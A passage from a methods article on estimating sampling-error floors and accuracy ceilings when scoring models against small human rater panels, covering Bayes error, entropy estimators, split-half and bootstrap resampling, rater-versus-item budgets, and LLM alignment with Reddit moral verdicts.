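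The proven guarantee for moment matching is much weaker than these rates suggest. It bounds the error by π/n, where n is the number of raters, plus a term for the limited number of items. With five raters, π/n is 0.63, which is larger than the maximum error of 0.5 from guessing that every item splits 50/50.

In practice the method did better than its guarantee. Tian and colleagues used records of 25,156 regular flights, each with at least 50 departures, to see how often each flight left late. From only six or ten departures per flight, they recovered nearly the same distribution of lateness as from the full records. They also examined about 8,000 litters of puppies to see whether p, the chance that a puppy is male, differs between litters. The average of p was 0.497 and the average of p² was 0.249. When the average of p is one half, the average of p² is at least 0.25, and it equals 0.25 only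 if every litter has the same chance, so the data were consistent with no variation between litters.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) choose the distribution that makes the observed votes most probable, without assuming a beta or any other shape. This method reaches the same 1/n rate when n is small compared with the logarithm of the number of items N. For larger panels the rate is 1/√(n log N), which is also the best possible. The best fit gives a single set of predicted vote frequencies, but many distributions can produce them. More flexible methods therefore remove the risk of choosing a bad shape but not the ambiguity in the table. They also estimate only how many items are divided and how deeply, not which ones.

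### Bayes error and Fano's inequality

The accuracy ceiling is based on the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any predictor can reach when it must name one verdict and is scored against a randomly chosen rater. The best guess is the most popular verdict, so an item's Bayes error is one minus that verdict's population share. With two verdicts, this is the minority share.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the lowest achievable error on two-way questions by averaging the less common answer's share over all items. This estimate is unbiased if the shares are the true population shares. Shares of raters' votes bias it downward, because any chance imbalance on an evenly divided item makes the smaller side smaller. With five raters, the smaller share averages 0.31 on an item that splits the population 50/50, 0.25 on a 70/30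 item and 0.098 on a 90/10 one.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that this bias is never upward. On an item with n raters and minority share q, it is at most q(1 − q)/(n(1 − 2q)), so it shrinks quickly with more raters on lopsided items. As q approaches one half, this bound grows without limit and the bias falls only as 1/√n, which makes contested moral questions the worst case for the plug-in estimate. Ishida and colleagues remove the bias when researchers know the true majority on each item, but the majority among five raters is often not the true one.

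Another route goes through entropy. If a predictor is wrong with probability e on an item with K possible verdicts and entropy H (in bits), Fano's inequality states that

H ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a two-way split with shares e and 1 − e. A high entropy thus forces a high error. With two verdicts, the inequality gives exactly the minority share. With more, it is usually too lenient. Suppose a population splits 60/40/0 over three verdicts. The entropy is 0.971 bits and Fano's inequality allows an error as low as 0.22, but the Bayes error is 0.40. The inequality treats the 40% as if it might be divided between the two other verdicts, and the same entropy would then leave a larger majority.

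### The same comments under several estimators

Inoshita used a framework called BACE (Bias-corrected Affective Ceiling Estimation) to measure how much the choice of estimator affects the estimated ceiling on real labels. The main dataset is GoEmotions, in which an average of 3.41 raters labeled each of 57,828 Reddit comments using 27 emotions and "neutral". For most of the analysis, Inoshita merged the labels into seven or four categories.

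BACE computes the plug-in and Miller–Madow estimates, plus two that rely on priors. One of these, the NSB (Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek) estimator, averages over many Dirichlet priors, weighted so that every level of entropy is about equally likely before seeing any data.

The framework's main estimator is a Dirichlet mixture fitted by empirical Bayes. Each category has a component for comments that most raters put in that category, and one more component covers comments on which people disagree widely.

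The hardest test is a comment on which all seven categories are equally popular. Its true entropy is 2.81 bits, but three votes can cover at most three categories, so the plug-in estimate can't exceed 1.58 bits. In simulation, the plug-in estimate was too low by 1.50 bits on average, Miller–Madow by 1.12 and NSB by 0.79.

The next table gives results for the seven-category version of GoEmotions. The Chao–Shen estimator adjusts for categories that nobody in the panel chose, and the shrinkage estimator pulls every split toward equal shares.

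| Estimator | Average entropy (bits) | Estimated lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.713 | 0.258 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.062 | 0.205 |
| Dirichlet mixture | 1.327 | 0.379 |
| NSB | 1.393 | 0.391 |
| Shrinkage | 1.547 | 0.385 |

The Chao–Shen and shrinkage errors come from Fano's inequality and the others from the Bayes error, so Chao–Shen can have a higher entropy than the plug-in but a lower error. For the same votes, the error floor is 0.258 with the plug-in and 0.391 with NSB.

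A RoBERTa classifier trained on these data has an error of 0.388 against a random rater. A third of that error is avoidable under the plug-in floor, and none is under the NSB floor of 0.391. The classifier's error is slightly below the NSB floor, which suggests that floor is too high, but the difference is well within sampling error. Any classifier's error against a random rater is an upper limit on the Bayes error, so each better classifier lowers the upper end of the range in which the Bayes error can lie.

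Inoshita also simulated datasets with a true floor of 0.261, each with 2,000 items and seven categories. The confidence intervals came from resampling the items.

| Estimator | Bias, 3 raters | 95% intervals that contained the true floor, 3 raters | Bias, 5 raters | 95% intervals that contained the true floor, 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.072 | 0% | −0.044 | 0% |
| Dirichlet mixture | +0.001 | 75% | +0.003 | 89% |
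| NSB | +0.064 | 0% | +0.040 | 0% |

Resampling items gives an interval that captures the noise from having a limited number of items, which is small here, but not the bias from having few raters. A narrow interval may therefore exclude the true ceiling. The range from the plug-in estimate to the NSB estimate contained the true floor in all 100 simulated datasets.

The simulation in which the mixture did well drew its population splits from the same family of distributions that the mixture assumes. It therefore didn't test cases where the assumed shape is wrong, an error that the moment limit makes hard to detect. On the real comments, with four categories instead of seven, the mixture's floor was higher than NSB's, the reverse of the expected order, so Inoshita treats the mixture's estimate there only as a reference value.

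### The claim that passed every check

Inoshita defines reachability as the share of a classifier's error that is unavoidable, calculated as the floor divided by the error. A value of 1 means the classifier has no room to improve. For the RoBERTa classifier, reachability ranges from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and on whether a statistical model first removes the disagreement it attributes to careless raters.

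These figures come from split panels, in which about 61% of the votes are used to estimate the floor and the rest to score the classifier. Splitting leaves only about 2.3 votes per comment for estimating the floor, and the plug-in's bias grows as the panel shrinks. As a result, the plug-in reachability before any votes are treated as careless is 0.52, which corresponds to a floor of about 0.20 rather than 0.258.

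Under the framework, a claim counts only if it holds in the least favorable case, which means for the lowest estimate of the floor, at the lower end of that estimate's 95% interval, and with both seven and four categories. The lowest estimate is the plug-in after careless votes are removed, which gives a reachability of 0.386 with seven categories and 0.383 with four. Across three settings of the removal step and three random splits of the raters, the lowest value was 0.3375. Only one claim met this standard, that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable.

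This bound is probably far below the truth. The plug-in estimate is too low by construction, and the removal step lowers it further. In simulations with as few raters as GoEmotions has, that step put the share of careless votes at 37.5% when it was really 21.2%, and the resulting floor was 0.216 when the true one was 0.373. The mixture's figure of about 1 may be closer to the truth for this classifier, but there is no way to confirm that from the votes.

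A wide range of estimates can still support a firm conclusion. The lower bound of one third is enough to reject the claim that a classifier's remaining errors are all due to the classifier. It doesn't support the claim that the classifier has reached the human limit. That claim needs the high end of the range, which depends on assumptions about opinion that three votes per comment can't test.

The percentage of error due to the noise floor also depends on the classifier as much as on the dataset. Four trained classifiers had errors between 0.382 and 0.419, and the same conservative floor made up 36% to 39% of them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that received eight examples instead of training, had an error of 0.526, of which the floor was 29%. It was the only general-purpose language model tested, and much stronger ones now exist. For comparisons between papers, the floor itself (at least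 0.150 here) is more useful than its share of one model's error.

### Two-verdict questions

Inoshita studied labels for emotion, offensiveness and irony, not moral verdicts. The percentages shouldn't be applied to moral verdicts, but the mechanism should still hold, because it depends only on the number of raters and the number of possible answers. Offensiveness and irony are the closer analogues, because their labels are yes-or-no verdicts from about five raters.

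For offensiveness and irony, the plug-in and beta-binomial estimates differ much less than the estimators did on the seven emotions. The floor is 0.173 to 0.212 for offensiveness and 0.206 to 0.261 for irony. Reachability still varies a lot, from 0.41 to 0.64 for offensiveness and from 0.36 to 0.67 for irony, mainly because the low-end estimate again excludes votes that the model treats as careless. The classifiers weren't trained on these datasets, which inflates their errors and makes the reachability shares too low. The beta-binomial estimate is higher than NSB's on both tasks, so NSB can't serve as the upper end of the range for two-way questions.

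For questions with two possible answers, researchers can estimate an upper limit on the Bayes error without a prior by taking the majority verdict of some of an item's raters and counting how often the remaining raters disagree with it. On average, this error rate can't be below the Bayes error, because a small panel's majority sometimes differs from the population's. If population splits are evenly spread and three of each item's five raters supply the majority verdict, the upper limit averages 0.30 and the plug-in estimate averages 0.20, while the true value is 0.25.

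The published scores suggest that the six possible vote counts are equally common in the *SCRUPLES* pairs. If they are, the moment limit can be applied directly, and any distribution that fits the votes gives the oracle a cross-entropy between 0.491 and 0.504, a range that includes BEST's estimate. Sampling error then accounts for between 57% and 64% of RoBERTa's apparent KL divergence, compared with about 60% by BEST.

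The accuracy ceiling for the pairs is less certain, since the oracle could match the majority of five raters 77% of the time under the three-group distribution and 89% under the four-group one. The extra votes help to choose between these distributions. Two panels of five would reach the same majority verdict on 76% of pairs under the three-group distribution, 78% if splits are evenly spread, and 81% under the four-group distribution. The published score for people was 0.804, and RoBERTa scored 0.783, which is above the oracle's 77% under the three-group distribution. Both results count against that distribution, and neither was available from the first five votes alone. Fitting the prior to all ten votes per pair would use this information directly, because ten votes determine ten moments instead of five.

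## Resampling experiments: split halves, bootstraps and panels of a hundred

Researchers can also estimate sampling error without assuming any shape for the distribution of opinion. They reuse existing votes by dividing the raters into groups, redrawing them, or taking a few from a very large panel, and see how much the results change. These procedures need little theory, but it is easy to misread what they estimate.

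### Splitting the raters in half

A split-half comparison works as follows:

1. Shuffle the raters of each item and divide them into two equal groups.
2. Compute the quantity of interest in each group, such as the share of "wrong" verdicts on every item.
3. Measure how far the two groups differ, or correlate their values across items.
4. Repeat with new random divisions, often 1,000 times, and average the results.

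The average agreement across random split halves estimates how well two separate panels of half the original size would agree, so ten raters per item give an estimate for panels of five. Repeating the split makes the result depend less on any one division, but it adds no information, because 1,000 halvings of ten votes still use the same ten votes.

Squared differences don't require shuffling, because the average squared difference between two equal halves, over every possible split, is exactly 4v(1 − v)/(n − 1). This is four times the noise term that the unbiased correction subtracts. Halving is more useful for quantities that have no such formula, like a rank correlation or a difference between two demographic groups.

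The main mistake is to treat the agreement between halves as the limit for a model, because each half is noisier than the full panel. The table shows the resulting gap for yes-or-no questions with ten raters each, calculated with the beta-binomial formula for reliability.

| Population splits across items | Correlation between two halves | Correlation between two full panels | Correlation between an oracle and the full panel |
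|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread (a = b = 1) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Contested questions only (a = b = 5) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

On the contested questions, a model that correlates with the full panel at 0.50 scores well above the correlation between the two halves, but still far below the best possible score.

### A survey with a thousand halvings

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used split halves to judge how well GPT-4.1 had predicted the results of the Baltimore Area Survey. Before the 2026 survey went out, they had the model answer as each of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, giving it that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions, mostly about neighborhoods, housing and transport.

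After 1,161 residents answered, the researchers ranked the questions by mean answer, by how much the answers varied, and by how far groups of residents differed. They correlated these rankings with the predicted ones, then randomly split the respondents in half 1,000 times and correlated the results from the two halves. The table also gives the correlation that a perfect prediction would reach with the full sample, calculated from the split-half correlations with the Spearman–Brown formula and the square-root rule.

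| Quantity used to rank the questions | Two halves | Perfect prediction, full sample | GPT-4.1, full sample | GPT-4.1, one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| City minus county residents | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Black minus White residents | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Conservatives minus liberals | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
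| Full-time employed minus unemployed | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The human ranking of mean answers contains almost no noise, so the model's shortfall there comes from its own errors. The rankings of group differences are much less reliable, even though the same people gave the answers. Only 51 respondents were unemployed, which leaves about 25 in each half. There were more conservatives and liberals, but they differed by only 0.15 standard deviations on average, so chance largely determined which questions seemed to divide them most.

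Bafna and colleagues label the agreement between halves as the ceiling in their main table, but the formula in their appendix implies that a perfect prediction would score higher. On employment, the model scores 0.57, above the agreement of 0.55 between halves, but a perfect prediction would reach about 0.84.

On the conservative–liberal ranking, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the 2024 survey correlated at 0.47 with a random half of the respondents, while the other half correlated with that same half at only 0.35. A model can agree with people better than other people do because its predictions lack the sampling error present in each half.

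An oracle would correlate with a half-sample at √0.35, or 0.59. Dividing the model's 0.47 by 0.59 gives an estimated correlation of 0.79 between its predictions and the true differences. The same calculation for the full sample, 0.56 divided by 0.72, gives 0.78. Both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations. The model's result may also have been luck, since a version fine-tuned on the 2025 survey reached only 0.09 with a half-sample, and the 2024 version's result loses statistical significance if any one of six questions is left out.

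### The bootstrap

A bootstrap over raters keeps the panel at its full size:

1. From the n votes on each item, draw n votes at random with replacement, so that some votes appear more than once and others don't appear at all.
2. Recompute the score from the redrawn votes.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. Report the middle 95% of the scores as an interval.

The spread across redraws estimates how much the score would vary if researchers asked a different n people. The bootstrap treats the observed votes as if they were the population, which is a poor approximation for small panels. If five people all vote "wrong", every redraw is also 5–0, so the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty is zero. The table compares the bootstrap's 95% intervals for the population share with the exact binomial and Dirichlet intervals.

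| Vote | Bootstrap | Exact binomial | Evenly spread prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% to 100% | 48% to 100% | 54% to 99.6% |
| 4–1 | 40% to 100% | 28% to 99% | 36% to 96% |
| 3–2 | 20% to 100% | 15% to 95% | 22% to 88% |

This failure is common with five raters because unanimous votes are common. Across all items, the bootstrap's variance is 20% too small on average with five raters and 10% too small with ten. A simple fix is to draw each item's population share from its updated beta distribution and then draw new votes using that share. However, this requires an assumption about the shape of opinion, which resampling was supposed to avoid.

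The bootstrap can also center an interval on the wrong value, because redrawing the votes adds sampling noise to the noise already in them. On an item that splits the population 70/30, an oracle that knows the true split has an average squared error of 0.042 against five votes, but 0.076 against bootstrapped votes. The interval therefore sits around 0.076, even though the oracle's true error is zero. Some researchers correct for bias by subtracting the difference between these two averages from the original estimate. With five raters, this removes only 80% of the bias, while the unbiased formula removes all of it.

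Redrawing items shows how much the score depends on which items were in the study. Bafna and colleagues redrew their 22 questions 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the correlation between predicted and real mean answers ran from 0.34 to 0.90, although the two halves of the respondents agreed at 0.98. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 22 questions, so adding respondents would reduce it little.

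Researchers who want to cover both sources of noise have to match the redrawing to the way they collected the votes. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, set out three versions:

- If everyone rated every item, redraw the items and the raters, and let each redrawn rater bring along all of their verdicts.
- If different people rated different items, redraw the items, then redraw the votes within each item.
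- If groups of people rated batches of items, redraw the batches, then redraw the items and the raters within each batch.

They applied these versions to simulated comparisons between an ideal model and a copy with 30% of its answers scrambled. On 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety, accounting for which rater gave each vote raised the p-value for a difference in accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045, with 5,000 votes in both cases. On a set of online comments that people rated in batches of 20, treating the votes as independent gave a significant difference in accuracy with 500 votes, while redrawing whole batches required 2,500. A study that ignores who gave which vote can therefore seem several times larger than it is. Many datasets don't include rater identifiers, so nobody can run the stricter versions on them.

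When each item has its own raters, redrawing both items and votes overstates the uncertainty of a simple average. Rater noise is part of why vote shares differ between items, so redrawing whole items captures it, and redrawing the votes within them counts it again. If true vote shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each item has five raters, the interval for the average share is about 11% too wide. Homan and colleagues redraw both levels to test whether two models differ. Their test merges the two models' answers and redraws from the mixture to simulate models of equal quality. It detected real differences with fewer responses than tests on item averages did.

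### Small panels drawn from a hundred raters

The most direct way to see what five votes miss is to subsample a much larger panel. Researchers take a dataset with about 100 votes per item, draw a few votes from each item without replacement, compute the quantity of interest, and compare it with the value from the full panel. Repeating this for different panel sizes shows how accuracy changes with the number of raters.

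Because the small panel is drawn from the large one, comparing the two understates the small panel's error. If p is the population share, the average squared gap between the share in n votes and the share in the 100 they came from is p(1 − p)(1/n − 1/100), whereas the average squared gap from the population share is p(1 − p)/n. The difference is slight for five votes, but with 50 votes the curve shows only half of the real squared error, and with 100 it shows none.

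The best-known dense dataset is ChaosNLI, which Baan and colleagues used in their calibration test. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected its 464,500 judgments, 100 per item, for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. About two thirds of the items ask whether a statement follows from a given sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The rest ask which of two explanations better connects the beginning and end of a short story. About 40% of workers failed the entry test for the three-way questions, and hidden test questions later screened out others.

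For the three-way questions, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The majority among the 100 new raters differed from the original majority on 25% of the items from one source and 32% of those from the other. Sampling error can produce changes of this size. If there are two possible verdicts and every population split is equally likely, 34% of 3–2 votes go against the population's majority.

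Chance is probably not the only reason the original and new raters disagreed. One item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether it follows that she is listening to music. The original raters voted 3–2 that it does, but 93 of the 100 new raters said the description neither implies nor contradicts it. If five people were drawn at random from a population split 93 to 7, most of them would hold the minority view about three times in 1,000. Chance would produce a few such cases among thousands of items, but the two groups also labelled under different conditions. The new raters had passed a screen, and Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *More Labels or Cases?* that one of the five original labels came from the person who wrote the statement.

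Nie and colleagues also measured how well people predict other people. For 200 random items from each of the dataset's three parts, they collected another 100 verdicts per item from new raters and computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two groups. The average was 0.042 for the two-way questions and 0.061 and 0.070 for the two sets of three-way questions. Sampling error alone would give about 0.040 for two-way questions and 0.063 for three-way questions, so nearly all of the difference between the groups is noise. This human benchmark is a panel ceiling, and an oracle's distance would be smaller by a factor of about 1.4, or roughly 0.04 on the three-way questions.

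The best of the nine models tested, all trained on single labels, had a distance of 0.21 on the two-way questions and 0.22 and 0.31 on the two three-way sets. On the set with 0.31, giving every option the same probability did slightly better. With 100 votes per question, sampling error explains very little of these distances. Even on the set where the best model scored 0.22, an oracle's average divergence (the squared distance) would be about 5% of the model's.

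On an item that splits the population 60/30/10, an oracle's average distance from the votes of five raters is 0.24, which is worse than the best model's 0.22 against the 100 raters in ChaosNLI. Anyone who compared the two distances directly would conclude that the oracle was the weaker model.

### Noise in the training labels and noise in the target

Guneet Kohli drew the small training panels for *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* from ChaosNLI. He trained on 2,179 of the three-way items and tested on 467 others, comparing the model's predictions with all 100 votes. He repeated each condition 25 times, combining five training runs with five random draws of raters. The baseline was the same model trained on majority verdicts.

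The table gives the full curves for KL and for entropy correlation (how well a model's entropy tracks human entropy), as shares of the improvement from 100 raters. It also covers a second dataset, 990 chatbot conversations each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. The full panel for that dataset had 58 raters.

| Raters per training item | ChaosNLI: KL | ChaosNLI: entropy correlation | Safety: KL | Safety: entropy correlation |
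|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Ten raters are enough for most of the improvement in KL, while the ranking of items by disagreement keeps improving up to about 50 raters. The same pattern appears in the safety data, but Kohli calls that replication exploratory. The two datasets differ in size, subject and number of options, and the model's earlier training also differed. In the safety data, the majority verdict was "unsafe" for 83.5% of conversations. With only two options and such lopsided verdicts, a few votes are enough for a good KL.

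Disagreement is hard to learn from small panels because a few votes give a noisy estimate of it. Entropy computed from 3, 10 and 20 raters correlated with the 100-rater value at 0.44, 0.74 and 0.85. Yet a model trained on three votes per item reached a correlation of 0.57 on unseen items, ranking them by disagreement better than three actual votes per item do. Training combines thousands of noisy splits, and much of the noise cancels.

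Sampling error does not cancel in the same way when few votes form the target. Kohli tested this by training on 80 of the 100 raters and scoring against the other 20. The model's KL rose from 0.136 to 0.171, and its entropy correlation fell from 0.643 to 0.577, although the model had hardly changed. The approximation (K − 1)/(2n) predicts that KL rises by 0.04 when a three-way target shrinks from 100 votes to 20, close to the observed 0.035. With a target of five votes per item, the same model's KL would be around 0.3, more than half of it sampling error.

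Models trained on majority verdicts lost a similar share of their entropy correlation, so the methods kept the same ranking even though their absolute scores fell. Kohli's curves make small budgets look slightly better than they are, because he used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training.

Adding pseudo-counts to the votes before training can partly make up for having few raters. Kohli tried several constants, and with ten raters a constant of 1/3 lowered KL from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 obtained with 100 raters. The entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, still below the 100-rater value of 0.640, and that rise could be due to chance.

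With three raters, the size of the constant mattered much more. Adding 1 to each count raised KL from 0.160 to 0.209 and lowered the entropy correlation. It gives the prior as much weight as the three raters, so a unanimous vote becomes 67/17/17. Adding 1/3 instead makes it 83/8/8. Pseudo-counts remove the zero probabilities for verdicts that nobody chose, but they don't help identify divisive items because they pull every item toward the same split.

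### More raters or more items

Researchers who can collect 2,000 votes could ask one person about each of 2,000 moral questions, or 20 people about each of 100. The better choice depends mainly on whether a single vote is an unbiased estimate of the score.

With a fixed number of votes, an average share is estimated more precisely by using more items with fewer raters each. The variance of the estimate is Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/(Nn), where p is the population share for an item, N is the number of items, n is the number of raters per item and E is the average over items. The total number of votes, Nn, fixes the second term, and the first shrinks only when items are added. With 2,000 votes and values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points with one rater per item, 1.7 with five and 3.0 with 20.

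The same holds for a model's accuracy against a random rater and for its cross-entropy. It also holds for uncorrected squared error if the aim is only to learn which of two models is better. Researchers who compare models on these measures should label more items. Li and colleagues cite a related result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, a large budget can be better spent on labeling new items than on relabeling old ones.

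Other scores, including total variation, entropy, Jensen-Shannon distance and the correlation between a model's shares and people's shares, require an estimate of each item's split before any averaging. Adding items doesn't remove the bias in these scores, so they need more raters or a good correction.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested the trade-off by simulation. They fitted Dirichlet priors to real datasets and drew population splits from those priors. A good model answered according to the split, and a worse one according to a mixture of the split and noise. They looked for the smallest number of votes needed to detect the difference between the models at the 5% level, with between 1 and 500 raters per item. The table gives results for three of their datasets, with 30% noise in the worse model.

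| Dataset | Accuracy against the plurality vote | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments, toxic or not | 2,500 votes, 1 rater per item | 1,000 votes, 120 raters per item |
| Chatbot conversations, three safety labels | 1,000 votes, 1 rater per item | 500 votes, 80 raters per item |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 votes, 2 raters per item | 1,000 votes, 140 raters per item |

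Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that benchmark builders should add items if the goal is to match the majority vote, and add raters, often to more than ten per item, if it is to capture the range of opinion.

This advice points in the right direction, but the optimal numbers in the table are too extreme to copy. A thousand votes at 120 per item cover only eight items. That works in the simulation because all items come from one distribution and the worse model is wrong in much the same way on each. A real model may predict opinion on lying well and opinion on euthanasia badly, and eight items would be too few to show that. The best number of raters also depends on the criterion. At the same budgets, 5 to 7 raters per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation.

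The simulation also gives each model as many answers per item as there are raters. Adding raters therefore also reduces noise on the model's side, a reduction researchers can get cheaply by sampling the model more often. According to the paper, the simulation doesn't cover models that output probabilities, and the researchers couldn't afford to check their results on newly collected data.

Homan and colleagues found that results depended on the measure in a similar way when ratings were on a numerical scale. For average absolute error, adding raters helped more than adding items, and with 1,000 items it took at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference between two models. Adding items helped more when the measure was the number of items on which one model came closer than the other. A small change in the human average rarely changes which model is closer.

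When the aim is to describe people's opinions, the evidence favors adding raters per item over adding items. Using part of ChaosNLI, Gruber and colleagues assumed that each item has one true label and estimated how often people choose the other labels. When they varied the number of items and the number of votes per item, a few items with many votes gave a reasonable estimate, but many items with few votes did not. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that estimates of how polarized an item's ratings are improve quickly up to about 20 raters and only slightly after that. Kohli's entropy correlation reached about 90% of its full gain at the same number. The match may be partly coincidental, since the best panel size also depends on how divisive the items are.

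Three votes per item can be enough to decide whether a model may replace one rater. Omar and colleagues repeated their test with panels of 3, 5, 7 and 10 on six datasets with low agreement, including ChaosNLI and *SCRUPLES*, and the results were stable. They recommend at least 100 items. The test needs only the average agreement across items, so it doesn't require a precise estimate of how people split on each one.

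Researchers studying moral disagreement usually want both a typical score over many questions and a credible estimate of how people divide on each one. A mixed design can serve both aims. With 10,000 votes, they could collect five on each of 1,600 items and 50 more on each of 40 of those items. The 1,600 items cover many kinds of question, and the extra votes on the 40 show how opinion is distributed, which five votes can't determine. The 40 should be a random sample of the 1,600. Nie and colleagues chose their three-way items because people had disagreed on them, so those items can't show how common such disagreement is.

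## Model and human moral judgments set against sampling error

If a study reports how many people judged each item, the formulas for sampling error can be used to calculate how large a gap between model and human judgments a perfect model would have had on the same data. Some studies of moral judgment have three raters per item and others about a thousand, so sampling error can explain anything from almost none of the reported gap to possibly all of it.

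### Thirty-two verdicts per dilemma

Russo and colleagues started with 22,451 dilemmas that people posted on Reddit in the second half of 2024. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each one to make the tested models less likely to recall the original thread. The researchers kept the 7.2% of rewrites that GPT-4o-mini never recognized as posts from that forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas.

A "council" that combined several models' answers came closest to the Reddit users' shares of "acceptable" verdicts, with an average gap of 0.22. OpenAI's models averaged 0.23 to 0.25, Anthropic's Claude models about 0.28 to 0.33, and four others 0.31 to 0.34. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap was about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for OpenAI's models. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

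The paper gives no noise floor for these gaps, but the binomial formula supplies one. Each model answered a dilemma as many times as people did. Suppose the population splits 50/50 and the model draws its answers from that same split. If k of n people and j of n model answers are "acceptable", the gap is |k − j|/n. Both verdicts are equally likely, so k + (n − j) behaves like the number of heads in 2n coin tosses, and k − j is the distance of that number from n. The average gap is therefore

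C(2n, n)/4ⁿ

With 32 human and 32 model verdicts per dilemma, sampling error alone would make a perfect model miss by about 10 percentage points (0.099) on average when the population is evenly divided. The average miss would be smaller on lopsided dilemmas, and about 8 points overall if population splits range evenly from 0 to 100%.

Subtracting this floor from the 0.30 gap on the most divisive dilemmas would overcorrect, as it did in the earlier five-rater example. The next table shows the average measured gap when the population splits 50/50 and people and the model supply equal numbers of verdicts.

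| True gap | 5 verdicts each | 10 verdicts each | 32 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

With 32 verdicts, a true gap of 0.30 produces an average measured gap of 0.30, because noise moves the two shares closer together about as often as it moves them apart. These errors cancel as long as the gap is too wide for noise to reverse its direction. When the true gap is zero, an error in either direction counts as a gap, so the errors don't cancel and the average measured gap is above zero.

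Whatever the pattern of the model's errors, noise can't make the measured average gap smaller than the true one, and it can't add more than the floor. The council's true average gap is therefore between 0.12 and 0.22, and between 0.20 and 0.30 on the most divisive dilemmas. If the gap is similar on most dilemmas, the true average is very close to the upper limit. If the council were perfect on half of the dilemmas and off by 0.36 on the other half, the measured average would still be 0.22, but the true average would be 0.18.

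The same gap of 0.22 would mean much less with smaller panels. With ten verdicts on each side, the true average gap could be as low as 0.04. With five, it could be zero, because even a perfect model would show an average gap of 0.25 on evenly divided dilemmas and about 0.18 across dilemmas of all kinds.

### Vote counts and consensus groups

These limits assume 32 votes on every dilemma. Russo and colleagues don't state the smallest number of votes on a dilemma, but the total of 51,776 works out to exactly 32 for each of the 1,618 dilemmas. If the counts varied freely, the total would divide evenly by 1,618 only about once in 1,618 times, so the researchers probably kept 32 votes for each. Even if the vote counts varied around 32 with a standard deviation of 5.7, the same as for replies per post, the average floor would rise by only about 1%.

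The groups they use to show how gaps grow with disagreement are harder to interpret. They sort the dilemmas by the share of voters on the majority side, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, and describe the groups as having a fixed width. But the five groups contain 324, 324, 324, 323 and 323 dilemmas. Filtering alone accounts for the total of 1,618, so they don't seem to have balanced the groups afterwards. The groups look more like five equal slices of a ranked list, in which case the labels only roughly describe their contents.

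If the labels are accurate, the models' scores look less impressive, because a forecast of exactly 50/50 on every dilemma would have an average gap of 0.25, as good as GPT-4o-mini and only slightly worse than the council.

Russo and colleagues also used the same votes to sort the dilemmas and to score the models, which creates the selection effect described earlier, though with 32 votes it is modest. If population splits range evenly from 0 to 100%, about a third of the dilemmas in the 50–60% group have a population majority above 60%. A perfect model that gave 32 answers would have an average gap of about 0.05 in the group with the most agreement and 0.10 in the group with the least. Some decline in alignment on divisive dilemmas is therefore unavoidable, but a gap of 0.30 in the most divided group is three times the gap expected from a perfect model.

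Comparisons between settings of the same model are safer because the human votes are the same for every setting. The gaps were 0.29 to 0.41 at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and 0.22 to 0.34 at temperature 1, where its answers vary more. Varied answers add sampling noise on the model's side, which worked against temperature 1, so the improvement must be real.

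The published paper and the July 2025 preprint by Russo and colleagues differ in a way unrelated to sampling error. The paper reports that 63% of comments blamed the author of the post and 27% sided with the author, while the preprint reverses these figures. The preprint's version is more plausible, since 54% of the *SCRUPLES* verdicts from the same forum blamed the other person and 30% blamed the author. This affects how to interpret the preprint's finding that models usually defaulted to "acceptable" on the most ambiguous dilemmas. If most commenters sided with the author, these models were following the forum's usual verdict.

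### A result below the floor

Russo and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing the prompt. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model a different set of moral values, such as care or honesty, for each answer and tells it to judge by them. It draws these values in proportion to how often people mentioned them when discussing similar topics. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most divisive dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05.

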